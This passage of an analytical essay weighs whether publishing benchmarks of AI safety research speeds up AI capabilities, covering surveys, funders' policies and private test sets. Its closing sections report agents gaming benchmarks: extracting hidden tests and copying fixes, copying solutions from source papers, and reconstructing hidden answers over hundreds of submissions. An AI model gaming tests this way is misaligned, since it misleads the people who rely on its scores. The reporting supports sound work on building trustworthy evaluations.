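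Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between agents. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the two sets of scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the measured correlation would be about 0.58. A designer might then report that a test overlaps only moderately with capabilities research when the overlap is large.

Even a precise correlation would leave out part of what people worry about. It describes how existing agents differ, while the worry is about what happens when a developer optimises for the safety test. An experiment could measure that directly. Someone could run AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent's scaffold, keep only the rewrites that do well on safety research, and see how much the agent improves at capabilities research. The result could be stated as a ratio:

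spillover ratio = (gain on capabilities tasks after optimising for the safety test) / (gain on the same tasks after optimising for a capabilities test)

The original AIDE² raised its agent's MLE-Bench score by 0.044. If a version selected on safety tasks raised it by 0.035, the ratio would be about 0.8, and publishing the safety test would be nearly as useful to capabilities developers as publishing a capabilities test. A gain of 0.005 would make the ratio about 0.1. The errors on those scores were around 0.01, so telling such cases apart would take many repeated runs.

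### The case for tests built on little-used tools

A group of safety researchers who had been helping coding agents run safety experiments argued on LessWrong that a test can mostly avoid spillover if its designers choose the right tools. Most of their experience was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training AI models. Agents have seen enormous amounts of PyTorch code in training, and the group found that they made only small errors with it, such as using an argument that some versions lack. They made much larger errors with specialised interpretability libraries, and often seemed to misunderstand what the library was for or how its parts fitted together. They kept failing to use one of these libraries, NNsight, properly even when given working examples.

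The group's explanation was that few people use safety libraries, so the training data contains little code that uses them. Existing benchmarks had the same bias, and the group knew of none that tested the automated use of safety tools. It therefore proposed documentation written for agents, guides based on the mistakes agents make, and a benchmark to test whether these aids work. Since agents already handle popular libraries well, the group expected this work to help safety research much more than capabilities research. It added that the leading AI companies may be more limited by computing power than safety researchers are, in which case better coding agents would speed the companies up less.

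The proposed benchmark has three tiers. The lowest has small exercises, such as writing a function with TransformerLens, an interpretability library, to print the dimensions of one layer's output. A middle-tier task might be to train an interpretability tool with an existing package. In the top tier, the agent runs a whole experiment or reproduces a published paper. Besides recording success or failure, the benchmark could measure the time, attempts and tool calls an agent needs, and rate each part of a larger task separately.

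The argument is most convincing for the lowest tier. Knowing the commands of TransformerLens is of little use for training a larger model. But a short guide could supply the same knowledge, and an agent that can do every small exercise may still be a poor researcher. Reproducing a paper is much better evidence of whether AI systems can automate safety research, but it also takes far more planning, debugging and analysis. So in this benchmark, spillover probably increases with each tier, as does the value of the measurement. Scoring each tier and each part of a task separately would at least show where the points come from.

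The argument may not hold for stronger models. The group wrote its example guides with Claude 3.7, several generations behind the models researchers were testing in 2026, and described its experience without counting errors. Later work gives some reason to think agents have improved at interpretability. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that agents can produce useful explanations of circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out a particular behaviour, although no model was best throughout. However, agents may remember published explanations of well-known circuits instead of working them out, which would inflate their scores.

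This is weak evidence that agents have mastered the libraries, since someone had already located the circuit for them. Agents in Tan and colleagues' test also used a ready-made interface. Still, a stronger model that can read a manual and learn from its errors should depend less on having seen a library in training. If the gap between PyTorch and the safety libraries closes, the group's reason for thinking that a test built on those libraries helps safety more than capabilities will no longer hold. What the test rewards will then depend on which errors agents still make, as in the example of the 200 points.

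Another problem is that, however strong the models are, a developer could improve the score either by teaching an agent about NNsight in particular or by making it better at learning any unfamiliar library, and the second skill would be valuable in capabilities research. A company's private training code is missing from public training data, so it would be unfamiliar to an agent, much like a little-used library. The group's method for writing guides, in which an agent tries tasks, notes its mistakes and revises the guide, would work for that code as well.

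### Designs that reduce spillover

The invented example suggests doing the engineering for the agent. The designer supplies working code for data, training and scoring, and the agent makes only the decisions that the test is about. The LessWrong group proposed prepared environments of this kind to save time and to stop agents from accidentally changing the scoring code. Such environments would also remove many of the coding errors that a developer could earn points by fixing. But the test would no longer show whether an agent can carry out a safety project by itself.

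A designer can sometimes remove general ability through the scoring rule instead. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. In simplified form, for a model that gives its confidence in each answer, it has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

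Here c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. A model that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. The first part is zero for both, but the second is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other, so the Brier score favours accuracy as well as calibration. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that uses only the first part correlated 0.20.

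Few research tasks can be split by a formula. For the rest, a designer could give each agent a safety task and a capabilities task that differ only in their goal. The sycophancy task, for example, would be paired with one in which the agent tries to improve the same small model's mathematics with the same GPU and time limit. General research skill should raise both scores about equally, so the difference between them would mostly reflect safety-specific skill.

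Suppose agent A scores 60 on the sycophancy task and 70 on its twin, while agent B scores 55 and 50. Subtracting the twin score from the sycophancy score gives −10 for A and +5 for B, so B ranks higher. But someone who wants less sycophantic models should still use A. The difference is also noisier than either score. If each score has a standard error of 4 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 5.7. A developer could also raise the difference by making an agent worse at mathematics research. And publishing both tasks would give capabilities developers a task suited to their purposes.

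A related method that doesn't need twins is to adjust for general ability. The designer estimates the score expected from an agent of a given ability and reports how far the agent is above or below it. Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version and found that adjusted scores can still be informative. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA, they found that models that did less harm on AgentHarm were still much more likely to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72. Some correlation is unsurprising, since both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

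An adjusted score changes what a leaderboard rewards but not the tasks or the grader, so a developer can still train on the raw score. Ren and colleagues doubt that good intentions would prevent this. They describe how early research on whether image models cope with distorted pictures used measures that controlled for ability, but later research drifted away from them. In another case, a benchmark of social bias included ordinary comprehension questions for contrast, and Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer tests whose design already excludes general ability.

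In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asks researchers for realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems that show "flat or inverse scaling". Scaling is flat if larger models do no better than smaller ones, and inverse if they do worse. Developers can't raise their scores on such problems just by building a bigger model, so any progress has to come from a better method.

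Flat scaling can be temporary. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a set of language questions written to fool the best models of its time, may once have measured something separate from ability. By 2024, ANLI scores had a 0.82 correlation with their capability score. Scaling can also look flat because a test is so hard or noisy that every model does about equally badly, in which case the scores don't show what skills success would take.

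Low correlation with general capabilities does not guarantee low spillover, as a second request from UK AISI shows. The request is for a benchmark of reward models (models that score other models' output, often during training) that judge research advice. The benchmark's makers would have to show that scores are uncorrelated with the progress that comes from more computing power and from training on tasks with checkable answers, so a developer could not do well on it just by scaling up. But a reward model that could reliably tell good research advice from bad would provide the grader that fuzzy research tasks now lack. Safety researchers want such a grader to help them supervise AI systems doing work that people struggle to check, and a capabilities team could use it to train its research agents.

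## What safety researchers and funders have said about publishing

The best evidence of what safety researchers think about publishing comes from a 2023 survey by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. She wanted to fund better measurements of what AI systems can do. She expected the measurements to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits outweighed that harm. She first asked 47 experienced people in the field whether they agreed, to avoid the "unilateralist's curse".

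### The unilateralist's curse

The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people could each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous information. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has only a rough estimate of whether publishing would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. When publishing is harmful, that person has made the largest mistake.

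If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that publishing a certain test would do one unit of net harm, and that people's estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of one unit. A single person would wrongly publish about 16 per cent of the time, without being reckless or biased. If five such people could each publish, the chance that at least one does is 58 per cent, and with 20 it is 97 per cent. If the five vote and respect the majority, they publish the test only about 3 per cent of the time.

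Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies besides voting. People can share their reasoning, consider how a vote would probably turn out, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, a person should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 units when two people could act, and above 1 unit when four could.

The curse is probably weaker for benchmarks than these figures suggest, because the calculation assumes that people err independently, and safety researchers read many of the same arguments. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of publication would fall back to 16 per cent. A good benchmark also takes money and months of work, so few groups can publish one. A funder who pays many groups to build benchmarks increases that number, and so has more reason to check first.

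The curse also works in reverse. When any member of a group can block something good, the most pessimistic member decides whether it happens. By this reasoning, a research team that lets every member veto publication would withhold too many tests.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group, since people opposed by most of their contemporaries started much of what we now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique of their argument, emphasizes this admission. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explores how far people can escape the curse by treating others' behaviour as evidence. A researcher who sees that nobody has published a certain kind of test might conclude that others thought it harmful, but they may have lacked the time or money to build one.

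### Cotra's survey

Cotra chose 47 people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to include academics, company researchers, policy specialists and members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. Those chosen received a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the work she hoped to fund. Thirty replied, and 25 of those rated the independence of their views on the subject 4 or 5 out of 5.

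She first asked for their instinctive reaction. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. The other three either had no strong instinct or disliked it. She then asked for their considered view, ignoring whether she could do something better with her time:

| Considered view of the project | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

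At least nine people whose first reaction was not favourable therefore ended up in favour. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority, 25 out of 47, would still have been in favour. But most of the favourable answers were only "lean positive", and Cotra had told everyone her own opinion in the invitation, which may have swayed some of them.

Four people let Cotra publish their written reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, answered "positive" and was as confident as he ever is about AI strategy, though he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Cotra had something better to do. Jonathan Uesato also answered "positive", but was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, which he considered more focused on safety, less ambiguous to interpret and less closely tied to making AI more capable overall.

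Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, felt torn about the funding but leaned positive. His view depended on how much research into more capable agents the money would pay for. He thought funding a $5 million training run to teach a leading model to act in many game environments would be bad, but smaller runs that adapted existing models for less than about $1 million were probably good.

Nate Soares of MIRI answered "no idea". He accepted that people need to see what AI systems can do, but feared that tests would give a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. He thought even a good test might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities arrived. He preferred to work on hard limits to capabilities and on other ways of building AI. He mostly doubted that tests would bring the hoped-for benefits, and said much less about how far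 they would speed up AI.

The survey covered benchmarks of language-model agents on real-world tasks and related measurements, but not tests of safety research. It also did not cover whether every funded benchmark should be public, so someone could support the project and still want some of the results kept private.

It is still reasonable to infer that if most of these people accepted the risk of measuring agents' general abilities, they would probably not reject a test of safety research just because it also rewards coding and running experiments. Habryka's condition readily applies to such a test too. Few would object to including a modest agent for comparison, but it would be much harder to defend training a powerful new research agent to show off the test.

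The benefits Cotra hoped for apply less to a test of safety research. Cotra wanted to convince people that powerful AI might come soon, if that was true, and to make it possible to tie precautions to what AI systems can do. A test of safety research would mainly help people decide how much safety work to hand to AI systems. The answers are also three years old. Agents in 2023 could do little research of any kind, so a respondent who expected little acceleration then might answer differently now.

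### The funder's requests for proposals

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy published two requests for proposals, inviting researchers to apply for grants. One asked for benchmarks that would show whether AI agents could soon replace people in major professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research and development, "especially AI R&D itself". Open Philanthropy offered grants of $0.3 million to $3 million for this work and had awarded $25 million when it closed the request in July 2024. It acknowledged a "plausible argument" that such benchmarks could do harm by accelerating dangerous AI, but judged the benefits greater.

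Some of Open Philanthropy's rules happened to limit spillover. Applicants could not use the money mainly to design better agents, though Open Philanthropy accepted that some might improve their agents a little while getting results for comparison. Other rules made benchmarks more useful to developers too. Open Philanthropy wanted scores that rise gradually as agents improve, and recommended partial credit for unfinished tasks. Such scores give earlier warning of progress, but they also make it easier for developers to improve agents step by step against the benchmark, because small gains are visible.

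A test of safety research could probably have qualified for Open Philanthropy's funding. Open Philanthropy excluded tests of a model's own values or alignment, but not tests of professional work, and it gave MLAgentBench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, as an example of an eligible project. However, it didn't single out safety research as something it wanted to measure.

*Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, a slide presentation about the requests, includes a slide on "capabilities externalities", another name for capabilities spillover. The presenter, who was connected with the funder, wrote there that in some cases "risks can be mitigated by not releasing the benchmarks". The presenter personally thought that for most benchmarks, better governance and agreement about what AI can do were worth speeding up capabilities. The slide doesn't name any benchmark that should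 be withheld.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for tests of AI research more prominently, putting AI research and development at the top of the list of capabilities it wanted new benchmarks to cover, with grants of up to $5 million. It argued that AI systems that can do this research could speed up progress beyond society's ability to respond. It also expected AI systems to probably be better at AI research than at other kinds, so their ability at it can serve as an early indicator of their ability at other research. Much like Uesato, it preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of the general skills behind them.

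### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI agents can do. He made the most detailed case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued for sharing tasks, evaluation methods, results and observations about agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design when they are hard to separate from the results.

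Christiano was one of Cotra's respondents, and Open Philanthropy has disclosed that the two are married, so their views are not entirely independent evidence. He also noted that opponents of sharing had mostly not written down their case, which makes it harder to judge.

Christiano's main reason for sharing information about AI capabilities is that people who underestimate AI systems take too few precautions. A company may protect a model poorly against theft because it doesn't realise what a thief could do with it, or may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to what AI can visibly do. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

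He accepted that sharing has downsides, since correcting people's underestimates may lead them to invest more, and better evaluations may help researchers make progress. His "wild guess" was that the benefits are five to ten times as large, and he gave several reasons for thinking the downsides are small.

People at AI companies already know their models well from daily use, so published results mostly inform outsiders. AI enthusiasts are already pushing so hard that shortages of chips and trained researchers limit how much more enthusiasm can speed up progress. Researchers also often find the same improvement independently. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people discovered that the model did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

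Another reason concerns timing. If investors pour money into AI agents today, they use up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later, so progress later is slower. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later. He also thought that a day of preparation is worth at least twice as much once AI is very powerful, because safety researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. In a simple formula:

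net effect = (days gained later × value of a later day) − 1

Here the value of a day lost now is 1. With Christiano's figures of 0.5 and 2, the result is zero, so the acceleration does no net harm. But that conclusion depends heavily on the 0.5, which nobody has measured. Christiano considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible, which gives results from −1, a full day lost with nothing in return, to +0.8.

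This part of the argument has also weakened since 2023. Christiano expected neglected areas to give back the most time, and agents were then relatively neglected, while billions went into larger models. Barber and Denain's interviews, described earlier, suggest that companies now spend heavily on training agents. That probably leaves less neglected progress to use up early, and so less time to win back. His argument that outsiders learn the most from public results has held up better.

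In the discussion under Christiano's post, Habryka agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, but disagreed that better agents help safety. Christiano expected people to build agents out of steps that humans can follow, while Habryka expected companies to train agents directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. Another commenter replied that someone can doubt that better agents are safe and still favour publishing evaluations, as long as they take great care with anything that could reveal how to improve the agents.

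Another commenter's first question was what people would do anyway. Testing an agent under controlled conditions adds little risk if someone will soon build a similar one regardless, but building a better agent that nobody else would have tried is much harder to justify. By the same reasoning, publishing safety-research tasks that any competent team could write in a week would have little effect on developers.

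Christiano also addressed Cotra's worry. He wrote that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus about a risk, but he believed that most safety researchers favored sharing. He would have been more doubtful if most people in a relevant community had opposed it. Cotra's results a few weeks later mostly supported his belief, at least for the senior people she asked.

### Known cases of holding something back

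The nearest documented case is from ARC Evals. On 1 August 2023, the day after his post appeared, Christiano added a note about the team's newly published evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude. The team had left out transcripts, details of the agents it had built and an in-depth discussion of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more.

His note doesn't give the team's reason for the omissions. The team had asked him to write about the risks of sharing, so concern about acceleration was probably part of the reason. But ARC Evals did publish an evaluation of how well agents could act by themselves, which had no special connection to safety research.

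METR, the successor organisation, has been much more open. In 2025 it published its "time horizon" measure, which estimates the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that an AI system can complete half the time. In episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), METR researcher David Rein explained that it concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the catastrophic risks it worries about most depend on those skills. AI companies are also trying hard to improve these skills.

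A forum commenter objected to the measure for that reason. The commenter found it helpful for forecasting but called it roughly the last benchmark companies should be optimising, because it rewards acting independently for a long time on tasks relevant to AI improving itself. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that companies, unlike the public, already believed in self-improving AI and were aiming for it, so publishing told the public something the companies already knew.

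The researcher's reply included a rough test of how much harm the measure was doing. If it mainly sped up AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic and setting targets in their plans in hours of time horizon. The researcher didn't see this happening. A commenter who appeared to work at one of the companies agreed that they cared about long tasks and AI research, but said this had nothing to do with METR's benchmark. This testimony is useful, but the commenter might not notice all of the benchmark's influence on colleagues, and has some interest in playing it down.

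METR made a few choices that reduce the pressure to compete. It didn't colour its chart by company or publish a leaderboard, and it kept many tasks private. The researcher said these choices might lessen the push towards self-improving AI, but that the tasks were private largely to protect the benchmark's integrity. METR could also have published less often, promoted the work less or made the benchmark worse. The researcher found none of these options appealing at the time, but thought that might change.

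Other people have objected to capability tests without stopping them. One critic called a planned experiment on language models "a capabilities game" and hoped it would be useless for bragging. The experiment's author replied that the objection would rule out nearly all measurement of AI, and that it seemed very hard to keep AI safe without understanding what it can do, but agreed that the experiment wasn't alignment work. Another critic described benchmarks as the way people optimise for capabilities, but later limited the claim to benchmarks that companies have some reason to optimise for. Those would include a test of safety research that mostly rewards general research skill.

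Anthropic provides a clearer precedent for withholding work, though for capabilities research rather than benchmarks. In 2023 it said that it rarely published this research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. The policy shows that fear of acceleration can keep finished work unpublished, but not that any benchmark has been withheld for this reason.

No one is known to have said, between 2024 and 2026, that they withheld, delayed or dropped a test of automated research, including safety research, for fear of speeding up AI capabilities. The documented steps are milder, such as leaving out details or avoiding a leaderboard, and they all concern tests of general capabilities.

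### Why the lack of cases proves little

Unpublished benchmarks leave almost no public record. Researchers seldom write about projects they have abandoned, and many who worry about speeding up capabilities would drop the idea before building anything. Anyone who built a benchmark and withheld it would also have a reason not to mention it, since announcing it would show others that it can be done.

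Suppose, for illustration, that ten teams had each withheld a test of safety research, and that each had a one in ten chance of saying so in public. The chance that all ten stayed silent would be 0.9 to the power of ten, or 35 per cent. For two teams it would be 81 per cent. The silence therefore makes it less likely that there are dozens of withheld tests, but it is hardly any evidence against there being one or two.

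Some institutions are clearly not deterred. UK AISI publicly asks for data on alignment problems that might arise when AI systems automate research, and for the benchmark of research advice described earlier. Anthropic published its experiments with automated alignment researchers. One forum author has proposed a test in which agents reproduce the newest alignment papers, with new papers swapped in as new models appear. But these examples don't show how many others were deterred, since those people would not appear among them. Researchers could anonymously survey benchmark builders about what they have left unpublished and why, which Cotra's survey did not cover.

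## Ways to keep a test private, and what each one prevents

A slide on Open Philanthropy's requests mentioned "not releasing" a benchmark as a remedy for spillover. That could mean withholding the answers, most of the tasks, all of the tasks or even the scores, and each choice leaves developers with something different to work with.

### The options, from most to least open

Suppose a builder has 20 tasks like the earlier sycophancy one, and in each the agent must fix a different failure in a small model.

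With a full release, anyone can download the tasks and the grader. If the builder publishes the tasks but hides the answers, developers have to submit their agents' work for grading. Hiding the answers protects a research test less than an arithmetic test. The "answers" to the sycophancy task are mainly the questions the evaluator asks the trained model, and a developer could use any public sycophancy benchmark instead.

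The builder could also publish three tasks as examples and keep the other 17 private, or publish no tasks and report only how each system scored. The builder could give the tasks only to approved users, such as a government institute and a few safety teams, under an agreement. Or one organisation could build and use the test without sharing the results.

The table applies these options to the ways a test can speed up AI research. The ratings are a judgement.

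| Option | Tuning or training on the tasks | Finding weak spots | Publicity | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Open | Open | Open | Tasks, grading and scores |
| Public tasks, hidden answers | Partly closed, since developers need a grader of their own or the builder's marking | Open | Open | Tasks and scores, but not the grading |
| A few public examples, private set | Partly closed, since the examples can serve as seeds for new tasks | Partly closed | Open | The examples, but not whether the other tasks resemble them |
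| Private tasks, published scores | Mostly closed, since developers can imitate only what the descriptions reveal | Mostly closed | Open | Scores and method |
| Approved users only | Closed to everyone else | Closed to everyone else | Closed if users keep the scores secret | Only what approved users confirm |
| One organisation only | Closed to everyone else | Closed to everyone else | Closed unless it announces results | Nothing |

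The methods in the last two rows protect only against people who aren't approved to use the test. If an AI company is approved, the test is as useful to that company as a full release would be.

### Protecting the score and protecting the world

Benchmark builders keep tasks private for two reasons, which are hard to tell apart from outside. They want to prevent contamination, which would make scores inaccurate, and spillover, in which developers use the test to build better research agents.

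Contamination raises a score without improving the skill behind it, whereas spillover happens only if the skill improves. For example, two developers might each have an agent that would score 50 on a held-out test. One trains its agent on leaked copies of some older tasks, and the agent scores 80 on those but still 50 on the held-out ones. The other trains its agent on research tasks of its own, and the agent scores 70 on the held-out ones. The held-out test measures both agents correctly, but the second developer also learns from its score that its training worked, and the better agent can go on to do capabilities research.

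Hiding tasks can even make a test a better target, because hidden data screens out false gains, as it did in the AIDE² experiment.

A hidden test is less convenient for developers because they can't run it a hundred times in a night. They have to make their own practice tasks and wait for an occasional official score. How much this slows them down depends on how often the test's builder will score the developers' agents and how much the builder reveals about the test's contents.

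In its 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy wanted builders to keep representative test sets out of published benchmarks to avoid contamination. It separately asked, in a list on disclosing results responsibly, for guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets", so it evidently didn't think private test sets had already solved that problem.

### METR's private tasks and RE-Bench

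METR's stated reasons for secrecy are mostly about contamination. It asks its task writers to keep their code in private repositories so that the code stays out of future models' training data. HCAST, which supplies many of METR's tasks, labels each task by how exposed it is. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, only METR has seen and used the "fully private" tasks, while other labels mark tasks whose problem is available online, with or without the solution.

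METR also guards against tuning its scaffolds to the tasks it tests on. In earlier work on how much improving scaffolds helps, it used new tasks because the old ones had already influenced its scaffold design. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small development set, then measures the model on a separate, larger test set. When METR tests an open-weight model, it also looks for a hosting company with zero data retention, meaning the company keeps no record of the tasks that pass through its servers.

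These precautions all make the measurement more accurate, which fits the main reason the METR researcher on the forum gave for keeping tasks private.

The same suite includes RE-Bench, the public benchmark behind Intology's announcement. RE-Bench supplies some of the suite's longest tasks and is the part most directly about automating AI research. If METR had mainly wanted to limit spillover, it would probably have hidden RE-Bench first. This is an inference from what METR hid and released, and METR may have had other reasons for releasing RE-Bench, such as letting researchers check its comparison with human experts.

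Developers can train for a benchmark without seeing its private tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, explains how. The best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and the author counted only 14 tasks of that length. HCAST's documentation gives each task's topic, and most tasks in roughly this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could generate or buy similar tasks and train on them. Solving one more of the 14 tasks would raise a model's success rate on them by about seven percentage points, and the author argued that solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen its time horizon.

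The author did not accuse any company of doing this and thought companies had other reasons to work on these skills. But the method requires only a list of topics, and it would also work for a test of safety research. A description such as "reduce sycophancy in a two-billion-parameter model within eight hours" gives a developer most of what it needs to build a practice version.

However, the author could criticise the measure only because METR and HCAST had published so much about the tasks. One of the researchers behind the measure replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of their list of reasons people overrate it. If METR had also kept the task descriptions secret, outsiders would have found this weakness much harder to spot.

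### ARC Prize's semi-private sets

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game benchmarks meant to measure how well a system learns something new. It publishes some tasks and divides the rest into two hidden sets, which have 120 tasks each in ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set, so those tasks pass through the servers of the companies that make the models. It uses the private set to pick the winners of its competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to that set.

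ARC Prize requires zero data retention from companies whose models it tests, but admits that some tasks may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. In its published policy, it also describes the evaluations as "Not a Development Tool", so companies should not expect repeated scores to help them improve a model. Sponsors, which include AI companies, get no privileged access to hidden tasks.

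A hidden set can expose a system that fits the public tasks too closely. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39 per cent on public tasks and 17 per cent on semi-private ones. Overfitting probably explains only part of that drop, because the public tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI were easier. Claude 3.5 also fell, from 21 to 14 per cent. But Ryan Greenblatt's entry did not drop, scoring 42 per cent on the public tasks and 43 per cent on the semi-private ones.

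ARC Prize says it keeps a test set hidden so that scores reflect generalisation rather than overfitting. It describes the spirit of its competition as open-sourcing progress towards artificial general intelligence, and winners must publish their code to receive prize money. So an organisation that wants faster progress has adopted nearly the same secrecy that someone worried about spillover might choose.

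Anyone can optimise for the hidden tasks by practising on the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation matched the public and hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2 so closely that it expects scores to differ by less than one percentage point if a system hasn't overfitted. This makes scores comparable across sets, but it also makes the public tasks good practice for the hidden ones. A builder who publishes three representative examples of a safety-research test faces the same trade-off. Unrepresentative examples would help developers less, but would also give outsiders a poor idea of what the scores mean.

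Hiding the tasks doesn't stop publicity either. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 88 per cent at about a hundred times the cost per task. It was the first system to pass the nominal human baseline. A result on hidden tasks is arguably better publicity, because readers have less reason to suspect that the model memorised the answers.

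Zero data retention agreements also depend on trust. A test of safety research would probably expose more than a puzzle does, since the company's servers would handle the briefing, the code and hours of the agent's work. Open Philanthropy asked for research into ways to test a model without revealing the test to its developer, for example by running the model and the test inside secure hardware. It thought such methods would need significant breakthroughs to solve the problem.

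### FrontierMath and a funder with access

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The problems were not published, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and was one of the companies most interested in a high score, had access to problems in it.

Open Philanthropy cited the benchmark as an example of rapid progress because leading models scored below 2 per cent when it came out and o3 later scored 25 per cent. It added in a footnote that OpenAI had run the test and reported the score itself, used much more computing power for each answer, and had access to the benchmark. Any of these could make the result hard to compare with earlier ones. Having access doesn't mean OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders also have to rule that out as an explanation for the higher score.

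The usual defence against contamination is to keep the problems unpublished, which reduces the chance that they enter a model's training data from the open web. This doesn't stop a company that already has the problems, such as the test's funder, from using them. Testing the funder's model on problems the funder has never seen can show whether exposure to the others inflated its score, and ARC Prize uses hidden sets in much the same way. But it can't show whether the funder used the problems it had to make the model better at mathematics in general, because that real improvement would also raise the score on unseen problems.

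The same could easily happen with a test of safety research, because such tests need a lot of computing power and AI companies are obvious sponsors. A company that paid for the test in return for access would get a target that its competitors lacked. Anyone keeping a test private to prevent spillover would need a rule like ARC Prize's that no one can buy access to hidden tasks.

### When the agent finds the answers

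Even if no developer sees the hidden answers, the agent taking the test may find them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) examines 2,385 logs from 15 agent benchmarks. Shao and colleagues had a language model check each log for a shortcut the agent could reach, evidence that the agent used it, and credit from the grader for the result. They then checked the model's findings against the records.

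In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair a fault in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. Whoever built the task had left the corrected code and the hidden tests in the agent's container, the sealed-off workspace where it ran. The agent extracted the test file and ran it. It also confirmed that its changed files were identical to the corrected versions, then submitted the existing fix. The task was meant to test whether the agent could diagnose the fault, but the agent could pass by copying the answer.

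A machine-learning task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering, had a similar flaw. The agent was supposed to train the smallest neural network that could judge positions in the game Connect-3. The correct labels for the held-out positions were in a folder the agent could read, so a program with no neural network could have scored perfectly by looking them up. There was no evidence that the agent did this.

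Shao and colleagues report evidence of "exposures and reward hacking" in 24 of 36 AutoLab tasks (66.7 per cent). But their detailed audit counts tasks in which a shortcut was available, including several that agents solved honestly. The figure is good evidence that builders often fail to isolate a test, but much weaker evidence of how often agents cheat.

Agents used shortcuts in FrontierScience, a set of scientific research problems from OpenAI. Shao and colleagues judged 331 of 494 successful attempts by two models misleading, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. On a subset of tasks, agents without access to the source scored 0.447 lower. In a check against 53 hand-labelled logs, the method missed nine of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest solutions, so the true number of misleading attempts may be higher.

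If a test of safety research is built from published papers, agents that can search the web could find the hidden answers in those papers. Blocking web access would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from reading the literature, which is a normal part of research. Using unpublished results would avoid the problem until someone published them.

These failures damage the measurement more than they help capabilities research. An agent that copies an answer hasn't become better at research, and a developer that trained on a leaky task would mostly teach its agent to look for answer files. Repairing the leak makes the score more trustworthy but also makes the task better training material. A leak could still add to spillover if an agent running on a commercial model opens the hidden files, because their contents then pass through the developer's servers and a test meant to be fully private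 becomes semi-private.

### Leaks through repeated submissions

Hidden answers can also leak through the scores. Suppose a test has 50 hidden yes-or-no labels and the grader reports only how many answers are correct. An agent can submit a guess, change one answer and submit again, and the change in score shows which of the two answers is right. By repeating this for each answer, the agent can recover all 50 labels in at most 51 submissions without opening any files.

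Feedback on individual cases leaks the hidden answers faster. Shao and colleagues describe an incident that the builders of another benchmark, EdgeBench, found in their cylinder_wake task. The grader returned the error on each case, and an agent used more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden targets. This raised its score by 0.835, compared with 1 for an empty submission that wrongly earned full marks on a different benchmark.

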